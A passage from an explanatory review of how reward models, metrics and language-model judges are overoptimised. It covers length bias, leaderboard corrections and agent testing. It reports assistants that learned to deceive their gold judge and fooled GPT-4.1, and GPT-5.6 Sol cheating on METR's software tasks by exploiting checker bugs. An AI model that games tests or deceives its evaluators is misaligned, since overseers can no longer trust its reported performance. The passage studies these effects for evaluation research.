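Some of the more independent metrics also have weaknesses. Most estimators and metrics learn from the same WMT ratings, as He and colleagues point out, and so does BLEURT. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight for word alignment and the language directions for training, so it influenced the system, though much less than MetricX did. They also used GlotLID in both training and evaluation, so if it regularly misidentified a language, the error would not show up in the results. Gemini 3 Flash was not used in the reward, and its average score for LLaMAX rose from 57.25 to 67.03.

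Garcia-Estrada and colleagues say in one place that COMET has no overlap with the reward, but acknowledge elsewhere that it shares an origin with CometKiwi. Their main metric, chrF++, is independent of the reward. On the larger model's Yoruba translations, chrF++ rose by 0.12 while COMET fell, and the researchers suspect that the model had exploited the reward.

In Yang and colleagues' table, training on BLEURT gives the best BLEURT scores, and training on a language model's rankings gives the best scores from a language-model judge. They interpret the difference as evidence that BLEURT misses serious errors. It could also mean that language models share preferences, and the paper's automatic scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

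The other three studies asked people to compare the trained model with the one it started from:

| Study and direction | Trained model preferred | No preference | Starting model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Liu and colleagues, English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English to Traditional Chinese | 68% | 24% | 8% |

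In the study by He and colleagues, professional translators judged RAFT+ at least as good as the starting model in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. This is good evidence that training on a quality estimator can produce real improvements. It is weaker evidence for the individual safeguards, because no human raters compared models trained with and without them. In Liu and colleagues' study, the LLaMAX model initially produced overlong output, some of it in the wrong language, so raters may have rewarded the correction of those faults rather than better translation in general.

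Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also tested Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 0.4 to 2 points, and found no significant preference. Each language had only 50 pairs, so even without ties, a significant result required at least 33 to favour the same model. The tests could therefore have missed modest improvements or losses.

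## AI assistants trained and ranked by automatic judges

A translation estimator can at least check the output against a source sentence. A general assistant also answers open questions, writes stories and gives advice, and often no single text determines what a good answer contains. Developers score such answers with a language model acting as judge or with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores so that

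P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

matches the choices. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The commonest structural measure for assistants is the length of the answer. As in translation, optimising hard against a learned score can lower quality, and changes in form can account for much of the gain.

### Curves from a simulated gold standard

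Measuring how quality changes during optimisation takes far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a team at OpenAI therefore used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. The team trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the effect on quality.

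To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before optimisation and π(y) its probability afterwards,

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all answers y

The divergence is zero if the answers' probabilities have not changed. If two answers start at 50% each and end at 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37.

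For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n. An answer that beats a share u of all possible answers on the proxy becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Among the selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so without ties the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the change R in the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

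Here α governs the early gain and β how quickly it erodes, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
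| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. In the normal model of selection, quality never falls as n grows. The team therefore attributes the β term mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which answers are unlike those the proxy learned from.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Many developers add a KL penalty as a safeguard. Here the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, but the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

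A similar curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as direct preference optimisation and uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the GPT-4 win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### More preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain cannot exceed

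σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, but more data can.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score with n up to 8,192 increased roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two formulas. Under either one, returns diminish quickly. Using 500 times as much data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

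Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score. A developer who sees only the proxy score needs human ratings at several levels of optimisation to find the peak.

### A gold judge with its own weaknesses

A simulated gold standard doesn't measure how the gold model's choices differ from what people want. The OpenAI team acknowledges this, and also that reward models may be correlated with one another. Their gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, and any error common to both counts as quality in the experiment.

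*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. The gold judge was the language model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate it. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. After this training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how closely they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

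When assistants were trained with the direct scorers as the reward, their scores from those judges rose, but their gold scores eventually fell. Training with the reasoning judges produced assistants with very high gold scores. However, Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these assistants had learned to deceive the gold judge, even though its prompt included safeguards against such outputs.

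The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. A developer could easily have taken this result as independent confirmation, as with the second judges in translation.

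The reasoning judges were effective only if they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots along with its standards. The curves from simulated gold models are therefore good evidence of how two models diverge under optimisation, but a rising gold score doesn't prove that people would prefer the answers.

### How much of the reward is length

Learned translation estimators tend to score shorter outputs higher, but reward models for assistants have often favoured longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three kinds of data: web questions, technical questions and conversations. They grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. A gain within a band cannot come from answers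 moving into longer bands, so it estimates the improvement not due to length.

They also trained models with a reward that ignored content altogether and depended only on how close an answer was to a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

In the table, a win rate is how often a panel of simulated annotators preferred the output to that of the starting model:

| Data | Average length in tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Win rate, longest of 8 samples |
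|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The 2% for web questions is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A run that stayed closer to the starting model gave 15%, which is still low.

The length-only reward matched the learned one almost exactly. On web questions, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The annotators therefore didn't simply prefer longer answers, and training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty,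 the win rate on web questions fell to 53%.

The scores of the reward model for web questions had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, and the model predicted people's choices correctly 61.5% of the time. Balancing its training data by length removed the positive correlation but reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Another change halved the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, so at least some of the dependence on length was unnecessary for predicting people's choices.

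### Win rates at equal length

Length also affects rankings of finished assistants. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare an assistant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its developers did not control for length at first, because people in the data they had analysed showed a preference for long answers similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preference far beyond the range of those data.

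Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. For each assistant, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ · tanh(D/s) + instruction term

D is the length of the assistant's response minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of D, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being stronger on some tasks than on others. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate.

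Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the answer has a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking assistants to be concise or detailed:

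| Assistant and score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 preview, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

On the leaderboard, one version of GPT-4 wrote answers 44% shorter than the baseline's. The correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Another entry, which used a reward model to choose the best of 16 answers, gave answers 28% longer than the baseline's and dropped eight places after the correction.

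The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 assistants, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the closer match suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than theirs. The corrected ranking may still be biased towards longer answers.

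### Useful content in longer answers

The regression measures an association between length and winning, whatever its cause. If an assistant writes more when a question needs an explanation, and the judge prefers those answers because of the explanation, φ will be positive. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit for useful content. An assistant that pads its answers to the same questions with empty phrases could produce the same lengths and preferences, so the regression cannot distinguish the two cases.

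In the corrected figures, the GPT-4 preview's concise answers still scored 8.1 points below its standard ones, either because they left out something useful or because the correction was incomplete.

A controlled comparison can separate these explanations by varying length while holding quality constant, as Zhang and colleagues did for translation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with mathematics questions, because a correct answer can be shortened or lengthened without becoming wrong. It aims to ensure that verbosity alone never leads a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one, not to make reward entirely independent of length. Such a test is much harder to build for advice or fiction, where people may disagree about whether an added paragraph is useful.

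Systems can also be optimised to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction attributed the failures to length and raised it to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. Padding every answer by a similar amount might exploit the opposite weakness, because the length term would then be nearly constant and the regression could attribute the benefit of padding to the model's quality.

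### Style controls on human votes

Chatbot Arena shows voters answers from two anonymous assistants and asks which is better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, apply a similar correction to these votes. Their post first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary ranking gives each assistant a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts the vote. They add four measures of style to the regression: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the measure is

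(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

before standardisation. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With all four controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question shows its steps.

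Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each assistant's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features and the earlier ones lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users jokingly asked for insults. A harsh tone was part of doing the task well in those conversations, so controlling for tone also removes some credit for following instructions.

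Other leaderboards use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, with rankings from September 2025, controls for length, formatting and loading time. A model that answers faster can be more pleasant to use without giving better answers, so whether to control for speed depends on what the ranking is for. Publishing both the raw and controlled rankings lets readers see how much that choice changes the results.

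### Penalising length during training

Correcting a leaderboard changes only the reported scores. Correcting a reward also changes what the assistant learns, and it may learn something else that the reward model overrates. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model from which they subtracted λ points per 100 tokens:

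| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on trivia and more confident. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them.

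Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimisation moving from one bias to another, because shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt and reward models tend to score confident wording highly. This fits the results, but shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might lower accuracy even without a bias towards confidence.

They also retested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, and it was a poor guide to selection, as with Landesberg's judges. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. In one case, best-of-n accuracy on mathematics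 problems dropped by 3.6 points.

The strength of the correction also matters. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, using a critic model's score for each answer as the reward, and removed different amounts of the critic's preference for short answers. With no correction, the trained model's answers became 35.2% shorter. As the correction increased, the change in length was −4.2%, then +12.8%, and finally +33.6% with full correction. The paper describes such a bias as harmless when people only read the scores, but unsafe when a model is optimised against them.

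Length penalties do not reliably prevent overoptimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have become worse. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness on the optimised model's outputs, because scores on a fixed set of answers do not measure what the model will produce after training.

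### One model, three time horizons

Some tests of assistants that act as agents use a program to check whether the task is complete. This does not necessarily avoid these problems, because an agent can exploit the checker instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, tested it on software tasks.

METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies rather than solving the task as intended. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. Sol's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

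Suppose that an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts that involve cheating. The table shows the success rate in this invented example next to METR's actual estimates for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Invented success rate | Time horizon for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
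| Leave out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of counting these runs relies on a different assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, which assumes that Sol would have solved none of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as in its other runs on similar tasks, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. The checker's results can't show which assumption is right, because a pass obtained by cheating doesn't show whether Sol could have solved the task honestly.

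The estimates also differ so much because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few runs can greatly change the estimated task length at which success falls to 50%. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

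The choice of treatment also changes how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and below Claude Mythos Preview, which is estimated at 16 hours or more. Under either of the other treatments, Sol is far above both.

Even the lowest estimate depends on METR detecting the cheating, since undetected cases still count as successes. METR also says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. But OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, so this judgement is less independent than a reliable measurement by METR would have been.
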